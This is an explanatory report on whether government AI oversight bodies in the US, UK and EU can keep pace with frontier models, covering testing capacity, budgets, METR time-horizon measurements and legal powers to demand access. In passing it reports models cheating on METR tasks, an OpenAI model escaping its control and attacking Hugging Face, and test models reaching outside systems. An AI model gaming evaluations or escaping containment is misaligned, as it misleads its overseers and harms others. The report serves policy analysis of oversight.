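# Can government oversight keep pace with advancing AI?

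## What oversight capacity is and who has it

Government oversight of AI is the work public bodies do to find out what AI models can do, judge the risks and act on them. It centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The skills that make them useful to a chemist or a security engineer can also help someone plan an attack. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up an office to deal with frontier models: respectively, CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department; the AI Security Institute (AISI); and the AI Office.

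Whether such offices can keep pace is an open question because developers replace their models within months, while agencies and laws change over years. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the next version, GLM-5.3, 59 days later, on 14 August. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, dates the founding of the European office to 24 January 2024. The office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than thirty months later, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Some of that delay was deliberate, since lawmakers wanted to give developers time to prepare, and two releases by one company are a poor measure of the general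 pace. Still, the gap between the two timescales is too wide for small changes on either side to close.

### The five parts

*AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. Oversight capacity is a narrower form of this, the ability to find out what AI models can do, judge the risk and act on that judgment in time. It has five parts: access to models and information, technical skill, legal authority, money and computing, and speed.

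Access can mean getting the finished product, a version with its safeguards switched off, or the developer's own test results, and a tester may get these before or after the model's public release. The timing matters most for a pre-deployment evaluation, a structured test of a model before its release. The AI Security Institute counts early access among its main resources, along with a privileged view of how companies develop their models.

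Technical skill means having people who can design such tests and interpret the results. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, a skilled tester can tell whether the model is incapable of it or the testers prompted it poorly. Governments struggle to hire these people, and pay is only one reason. Pahlka describes the case of Jack Cable, who in 2017 beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software. The team that ran the contest encouraged Cable to apply for a job. A personnel officer rejected the application in the first round because he or she could not match the programming tools on the résumé to the wording of the job description. The department advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. Cable eventually got the job after several senior officials intervened. The case is old and concerns ordinary software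 security, and the federal government has since loosened its hiring rules for AI specialists. The American testing centre shows that a government can hire skilled testers. Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the centre with some of the strongest technical staff in the capital.

Legal authority is the right to demand things such as documents, models or explanations, and the power to order delays, restrictions or fines. An office without it depends on the developer's goodwill for access and can only give advice.

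An oversight agency needs money for computing as well as salaries. To test a model on thousands of long tasks, it has to run the model for a long time on expensive chips, and it competes for those chips with the companies it is testing.

Speed is the time from a model's arrival to a decision about it. Much of that time passes outside the laboratory, while lawyers settle the terms of access, officials clear the report and a minister decides.

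A hypothetical case shows how these parts depend on one another. Suppose a country has a testing agency with forty excellent engineers and all the computing power it needs. A developer gives the agency a model five days before its planned release. To test whether the model helps beginners with dangerous biology, the agency puts volunteers through three weeks of exercises. On release day, it has about a quarter of its results, none of them alarming. Forty more engineers would make little difference, because the volunteers would still need three weeks.

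Now suppose the developer hands the model over two months early. The agency finishes the test, finds a way around the safeguards that works nine times in ten, and writes a clear report. No law requires anyone to act on it. A rival is launching the following week, so the developer releases the model on schedule. The agency was excellent in both cases, but the public was about as safe as it would have been without an agency.

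The weakest part of oversight capacity limits the whole, but only roughly, because one part can sometimes substitute for another. Extra computing power lets testers work faster by running automated tests in parallel. A legal right to information gives overseers access. A reputation for skill may persuade a developer to fix a flaw that no law requires it to fix. More funding cannot, however, make an overseer's advice binding.

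### Why law tends to run late

Legal scholars call the mismatch in timescales the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a whole volume about it, published well before the current AI boom. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes the problem in two parts.

One half of the problem is that lawmakers write rules for the world as it stands. Marchant's example is the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress added a scale of requirements that were stricter the further a state was from meeting the ozone standard then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years, and in 1997 the agency changed it. The scale no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. AI rules can become outdated in the same way.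 Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, warns against rules based only on the scale of a model's training, since much recent progress has come from refinements after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Legal institutions have also become slower. Legislatures tend to act when a disaster makes an issue urgent, and may then leave the resulting law unchanged for decades. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before a new rule can survive a court challenge, a burden that lawyers call ossification. Marchant concedes that scholars still dispute how far ossification has gone. Courts follow precedent, which is meant to slow them down. Pahlka cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that the standard procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments, takes four years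 on average. She estimates that AI technology is out of date after four months. Pahlka is writing about the government's own use of AI rather than its supervision of developers, but an agency writing rules for developers would normally have to follow the same procedure.

A society in this position can slow the technology or speed up the law. Marchant thinks history makes slowing the technology very unlikely when it has large economic or military value, and so collects ways to speed up the law: laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, compulsory reviews, broad principles in place of detailed rules, and faster procedures. These all have drawbacks. Legislatures often renew expiring laws without close review, and one American fast-track procedure fails if anybody files an objection, so it suits only uncontroversial changes. Marchant's later essay on AI, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way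 to Approach the Pacing Problem*, argues for soft law, meaning codes, standards and voluntary agreements that no court enforces. Marchant defends it by adapting Churchill's line about democracy, saying soft law may be the worst form of governance apart from the others. In terms of the five parts, soft law gains speed but gives up authority. That trade is reasonable when developers want to cooperate, but bad when a developer has a rival about to launch.

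A faster legislature would still face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow", in the passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Businesses have invested, customers have changed their habits, and both will resist. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would solve the pacing problem, but in the early years it still would not know which law to pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Xavier relates, calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma": early action may lock in badly aimed rules, and waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

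Collingridge still saw some hope for control, and much of his book concerns ways to make mistakes easier to correct, such as keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on one. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but discuss his remedies much less.

History also gives some grounds for hope. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often did catch up. Governments made manufacturers clean up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they succeeded, partly because the chemistry of exhaust fumes was familiar even when the engines were new. Regulation of civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded for different reasons. Their worst accidents are rare and hard to calculate in advance,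 but the danger is concentrated in standard aircraft designs or a small number of plants, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in successive layers of protection.

This seems to carry over only partly to AI. The article's list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which fairly describes a general-purpose model. AI looks a little like nuclear power in that only a small number of companies can train a frontier model. That resemblance ends with open-weight models such as Z.ai's, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The article also counts lagging and then catching up as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. City air improves once engines get cleaner, but nobody can recall a model file from everyone who has copied it.

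### Who does the overseeing

The Biden administration founded the American body as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a turn from regulation to innovation. It took its present name in autumn 2026. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's list of tasks almost line by line, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It cannot give orders, and Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen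 to it. Its independence from politics is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judged it the more influential of the two because other parts of the British government use its work. This suggests that close ties to decision-makers can partly make up for a lack of authority.

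The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from developers, and impose penalties. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect. After only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the office has the skill and speed to use these powers effectively.

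### Keeping up and being enough

People arguing about AI oversight often confuse two questions. The first is whether oversight can keep up with the models, which depends on the five parts, including how fast a government can hire, what its laws let it demand and how long its tests take. The second is whether oversight that did keep up would be enough, which depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after testing, safeguards and regulation.

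AI can harm people even when the agency overseeing it is capable. An underfunded agency may be failing at a job that a better one could do well, in which case the remedy is a better agency. But a quick, expert and powerful agency may also fail to prevent harm, because a test missed something or because a criminal altered a model that somebody published abroad. Civil aviation has some of the most effective safety regulation of any industry, yet airports still keep fire engines beside the runway for the accidents that regulation doesn't prevent.

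In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI concluded from this that no oversight body, however capable, can remove every risk that AI models create, so society's defences, from software repair to the detection of disease outbreaks, must improve as the models do. Others have argued similarly.

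## How fast AI capability grows and how fast agencies grow

The gap between what AI models can do and what agencies can oversee has widened. This section compares figures on models' capabilities and costs with figures on the funding and staff of the offices that test them.

### Capability in hours and dollars

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of capability. It rates a model by the length of the tasks the model can finish, counting length as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires skilled engineers to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success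 is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though many people take it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. METR's human testers came to each task without background, as a new employee would, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what somebody who knows the job does in a day. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

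METR's first data, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Faisal adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

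The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimate of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time does depend on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to the larger task set in January, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

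Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range around 2024, so that year's rapid growth probably somewhat overstates their improvement.

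Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a score of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference equals at least sixteen months of progress.

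The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about as fast as task length has grown. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, working with the research group Epoch AI) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price halved roughly every three and a quarter months, which is about a thirteenfold drop each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full calculation.

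The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after models first reach it, at a rate of about 75-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it would cost about $13 a year later. Benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of finishing real work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, and a dangerous project needs more than cheap answers. But an agency cannot assume for long that only a rich laboratory can afford to use a worrying capability.

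### Budgets and staff

Meanwhile, the American centre's basic funding did not grow. Its appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| Year | A leading model and its 50% time horizon | Appropriation for the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o, about 5 minutes | $10 million |
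| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes | $10 million |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week | $10 million |

The rows match only roughly because budget years begin in October of the previous calendar year and METR changed its tasks before measuring the last horizon.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer, writing in the summer, gave a higher figure for the 2026 budget, about $15 million, and called the British budget almost six times as large. The difference is a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so the lower figure is the better guide to the centre's position since then. The two comparisons imply similar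 British budgets, of about $80 million and $90 million.

Staff numbers show a similar gap. Mahmood (2026) counted 20 to 30 full-time employees at the American centre in March. The count appears in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. AISI has more than three times the American centre's staff, by Transformer's count. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission's website. That number includes people who fund research and promote the use of AI, so the group examining frontier models is smaller.

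For fiscal 2027 the White House has asked Congress for much more. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, describes a request of $27 million for CAISI and 34 new posts for AI work in the budget programme that contains it. The same request would cut NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added, so the cut is less severe than it looks. But NIST's work on biotechnology measurement and standards would lose a third of its money while biological risk is one of CAISI's main subjects.

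Proposals for the centre's annual budget now range from $20 million to $100 million. Several come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of each of the centre's official tasks.

| Annual sum | Proposal | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | The House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| $26 million | "Limited" centre, by IFP's estimate | Think-tank estimate |
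| $27 million | White House budget request | Request for fiscal 2027 |
| $50–100 million | Mahmood's recommendation | Think-tank recommendation |
| $84 million | "Equipped" centre, by IFP's estimate | Think-tank estimate |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | Still a discussion draft in summer 2026 |

The $20 million in the Act is a ceiling. A House rule stops a bill from giving an agency more than a limit set by the Appropriations Committee, and Transformer reports that this blocked attempts to go higher. FedScoop instead reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment for $100 million in a June committee debate but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would require. At the July hearing he put the need "closer to $100 million a year". These bills would only authorise spending, and Congress would still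 have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

IFP's $84 million estimate is the most carefully built. IFP started from the jobs that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the centre, assigned staff to each at about $350,000 a person including overheads, and added allowances for support staff, contractors and computing. Two of its assumptions look optimistic. It allows roughly $6 million for computing, although Mahmood describes the centre as unusually dependent on costly computing. It also expects that a finished set of tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". But METR released its enlarged task set on 29 January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An agency that has to rebuild its hardest tests every few months will need more engineers than IFP allows for.

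IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if the centre received the same share of government spending as Britain's. That figure is less useful as a target, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

Elsewhere, governments have found it easier to create institutions than to give them working tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Most of the countries were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, or for controlling how risky systems are deployed. The assessment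 used only public information available by the end of August 2026, so it may have missed secret arrangements.

### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the cost of a slow response. If a measure doubles every T months and a rule takes L months to write, then by the time the rule arrives the measure has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If AI capability doubles every six months and a rule takes two years to make, capability grows by a factor of 2^4, or 16, in that time. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the factor is about 11, and with the recent 3.6 months it is about 100. Pahlka reported that an American agency takes four years on average to make a rule in the standard way, and over four years a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a factor of about 10,000. The trend isn't reliable that far ahead, but growth this fast is why a rule that names a fixed level of capability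 is likely to be out of date when it takes effect, while a rule that requires a developer to test each new model and report the results can last.

Because capability measures grow exponentially, shortening the delay helps a great deal. Halving the time it takes to write the rule reduces the growth factor to its square root, from 100 to 10 or from 16 to 4. Testing is already quick by comparison. METR's evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks, and a measure that doubles every 3.6 months grows by less than 10% in two weeks. For METR's routine tests, most of the damage from delay occurs before and after the test, while officials negotiate access or decide what to do.

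As a guide to how large an agency must become, however, the formula exaggerates. A model that can finish tasks sixteen times as long is not sixteen times as dangerous, and it does not take sixteen times as much work to test. An agency's workload is closer to

models tested × areas of risk × staff time per test

Suppose an agency tests ten models a year in four areas of risk, and each test takes three weeks of staff time. The total is 120 staff-weeks, or about three people's work for a year. If two years later it tests twenty models a year in five areas, and each test takes six weeks, the total is 600 staff-weeks, five times as much. Over those two years the time horizon would have grown about a hundredfold. A legislature would struggle to multiply a budget by a hundred, but five times the American centre's $10 million is $50 million, at the bottom of Mahmood's range.

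That calculation can go wrong in the other direction if tests lengthen as quickly as the tasks models can do. To know that a task takes a person a week, a tester has to pay a skilled person, and preferably several, to spend a week on it. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cheating adds to the work because human reviewers have to check suspicious runs. METR can choose which models to test, yet when it last updated its list in May, it had no published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR is a specialist organisation free of federal hiring rules, so its difficulty in covering even the notable releases is a bad sign for a small public agency.

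An agency's workload also doesn't rise in step with the danger from the models it tests. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and each new model can do one more step than the last. The first nine models add little risk and the tenth adds a great deal, though it takes no more staff time to test than the ninth. An agency with enough testers for an ordinary year can still have too few in the month when a model becomes able to complete such an attack.

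### Obstacles that money alone will not remove

Even if Congress voted the full $100 million, the centre would have to find people to hire, and it has lacked a permanent director for much of 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the July hearing that the experts it needs could easily earn more in private companies. According to Mahmood, the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000 a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200. Bonuses can raise total federal pay to $250,600, and only a special exemption allows more.

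Slow hiring procedures matter less for these jobs than they once did. The government's personnel office has authorised agencies to hire technical AI staff directly through 2028, without most of the rules that caused trouble in cases like Jack Cable's. Mahmood thinks attracting good candidates is now the harder part. The US Tech Force, a new programme that places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, gives some reason for optimism. It offers 1,000 places and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Many of those people were presumably not frontier AI researchers, but low pay does not seem to put everyone off.

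Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to relax. Recruits from AI companies usually have to sell most of their shares in technology firms. An employee of Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, can now find a buyer more easily but would still give up any later rise in the share price. The government loses good candidates because of these rules, but they also prevent testers from owning part of the company whose model they are testing.

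Security clearances add a further wait. Testing AI models for biological or nuclear weapons skills can involve secret information, which new employees aren't allowed to see until investigators finish their checks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* notes that days matter in an emergency, while federal hiring typically takes months. It finds that most of the relevant expertise is outside government, in companies, universities and nonprofit research groups. Agencies can already legally borrow these experts, but clearance and conflict-of-interest checks slow that down too.

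The institute recommends surge capacity, the ability to bring in outside experts for short periods in a crisis. A National AI Reserve Corps would keep a pool of specialists who had already passed security checks, and standby contracts would let agencies call on firms immediately. Mahmood proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs.

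A reserve would help most in rare emergencies. Frontier models now arrive too often for testing them to be a rare event, so the permanent staff would still have to handle the routine work. A reserve would also create a conflict of interest similar to the one with shares. Someone who tests models for 130 days and works for a developer the rest of the year has a strong reason to go easy on that employer, or hard on its rivals. Reservists from universities would avoid much of this conflict, but fewer of them have recent experience inside a frontier laboratory.

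An agency also needs somewhere secure to run its tests. Most commercial data centres are not accredited to handle classified material, and the government has few advanced chips of its own in facilities that are. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said that, to their knowledge, no one else in the Defense Department had as many on classified networks. Commercial operators that year were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips. Mahmood wants a secure facility with at least 100,000 of them in perhaps 18 months. That would be fast for a government project, but if the task horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold before the facility opened.

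### Is the race as uneven as it looks?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that comparisons like these measure the wrong rate. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. These products spread only as fast as people and organisations can change their habits. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. In medicine and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm, caution and existing regulation slow adoption further. On this view, the T in the lag formula should be the time serious use of AI takes to double. That could be years, which would give institutions time to adapt.

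Some of the newest evidence supports them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Kapoor was not surprised. The result matters for agencies in particular because they would very much like to automate the design of evaluations.

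*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can handle, based on METR's measure, with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work followed the benchmark at the same pace, it would be about eighteen months behind. Naam finds, however, that the gap has been widening. Eighteen months would help an agency that is trying to hire, but it is far shorter than the decades factories took to adopt electricity.

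Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI must spread before it can do much harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. That attack did not depend on hospitals or ministries first changing how they work. Criminal groups can also adopt new tools without a formal procurement process, and as the price of AI falls, more of them will be able to afford it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger for agencies that regulate medicine or banking, where organisations adopt AI cautiously, than for those that watch for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

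Google DeepMind's figures are more reassuring than METR's findings about Anthropic. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its capabilities had been improving at a steady rate, with no significant acceleration from using AI in its own research. METR, a nonprofit, reached its conclusions a month later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

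*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Google's position has become less clear. The News International reported that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

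The two companies may be improving at different rates. For an agency, the dispute is about how quickly it falls behind, and DeepMind's October figures, even if they hold, would not let a slow agency catch up. Steady progress on METR's scale still means that the horizon doubles every few months, so a rule that takes two years to write would arrive as late as the formula predicts. Acceleration would put the agency further behind, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over the same period.

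### How the drug regulator caught up

Public agencies have caught up with a growing workload before. In the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers for its new drug applications, and companies and patients waited years for decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge manufacturers fees and spend the money on reviewing drugs. In exchange, the agency agreed to review 90% of standard applications within twelve months by 1997. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

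The fees worked partly because they brought in more money when companies submitted more drugs. An annual appropriation has no such link. The American AI centre's, for example, stayed at $10 million for three years. The law also barred the agency from collecting fees if Congress let its own contribution fall below a set level, so that the industry's money would add to public funding rather than replace it.

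Industry fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs, and critics worry about what the companies get in return. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance targets with the companies it regulates. The deadlines may also have harmed drug safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed their data.

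CAISI, the American centre, could charge developers a fee for each model it tests, much as the FDA charged drug companies, but it would be in a weaker position than the FDA was. A drug company could not sell its product without the agency's approval, so it had good reason to pay for a faster decision. A developer that dislikes CAISI's fee can decline the test and release its model anyway. There are also far fewer frontier developers than drug companies, so losing the fees from one might force CAISI to lay off some of the people who test the others' models.

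## What governments may see and what they may order

No federal statute requires a developer to hand over a model, so a developer can refuse the American testing centre. The European Union and several American states can demand more. How much more depends on which of three powers they hold, and public debate often confuses the three. The power to receive reports lets a government make a developer tell officials or the public what it knows about a model. The power to test lets officials examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. The power to stop a release, or to set conditions on it, lets them act on what they have learned.

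A government can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a city might require restaurants to report cases of food poisoning but have no right to inspect their kitchens, or it might have the right to inspect kitchens but not to close them.

### Voluntary testing in Washington and London

The American centre gets access to models through agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these gave the centre access to major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for any public account of the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's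 *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Meta was in neither group. The centre has stopped publishing its results. Congress began asking why in August, ABC News reported.

AISI's access in Britain is voluntary too, and developers were slow to grant it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not given the British institute that access. Cooperation improved later in 2024, when the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with both companies. Those memoranda are not legally binding, so a company could legally withhold its next model, though doing so would be embarrassing.

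### The June order and its unpublished framework

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second American route for government access to AI models, run mainly by the security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, works with other agencies to build classified tests of models' advanced cyber skills. A developer may then ask whether a model it is still developing is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

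The order's wording leaves a lot out. It sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. Models qualify only on their cyber skills, so one that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at explaining how to make pathogens would not be covered. The Commerce Department, whose centre studies biological risk, has only a consulting role. In the order's favour, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, who will usually get a model before the public does, so agencies may see it some weeks before launch.

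A developer that refuses does not break any rule. Under section 3(c), no one may treat the order's provisions on frontier models as authority to require licences, preclearance or permits. But agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them. In the same month, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market (Forlini, 2026).

Officials had 60 days to write the framework for carrying out the order. On 4 August they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to go over it, but they would not publish it. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

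There is a fair reason to keep the tests secret. Developers could train a model to score just under a published threshold, and attackers could learn which skills worry the NSA. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because a small company needs to know whom to call, how long an answer takes and how the agencies will protect its trade secrets.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get powerful models early. The federation wants research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations. These centres have secure premises and do not depend on developers for money. The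 extra check would take time, though, and the window of at most 30 days is already short. The order provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so the agencies have to pay for this work out of existing budgets.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached computer systems outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring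 works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that managers fix the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, and the reports it calls for go to each company's own directors. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did, according to ABC News. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

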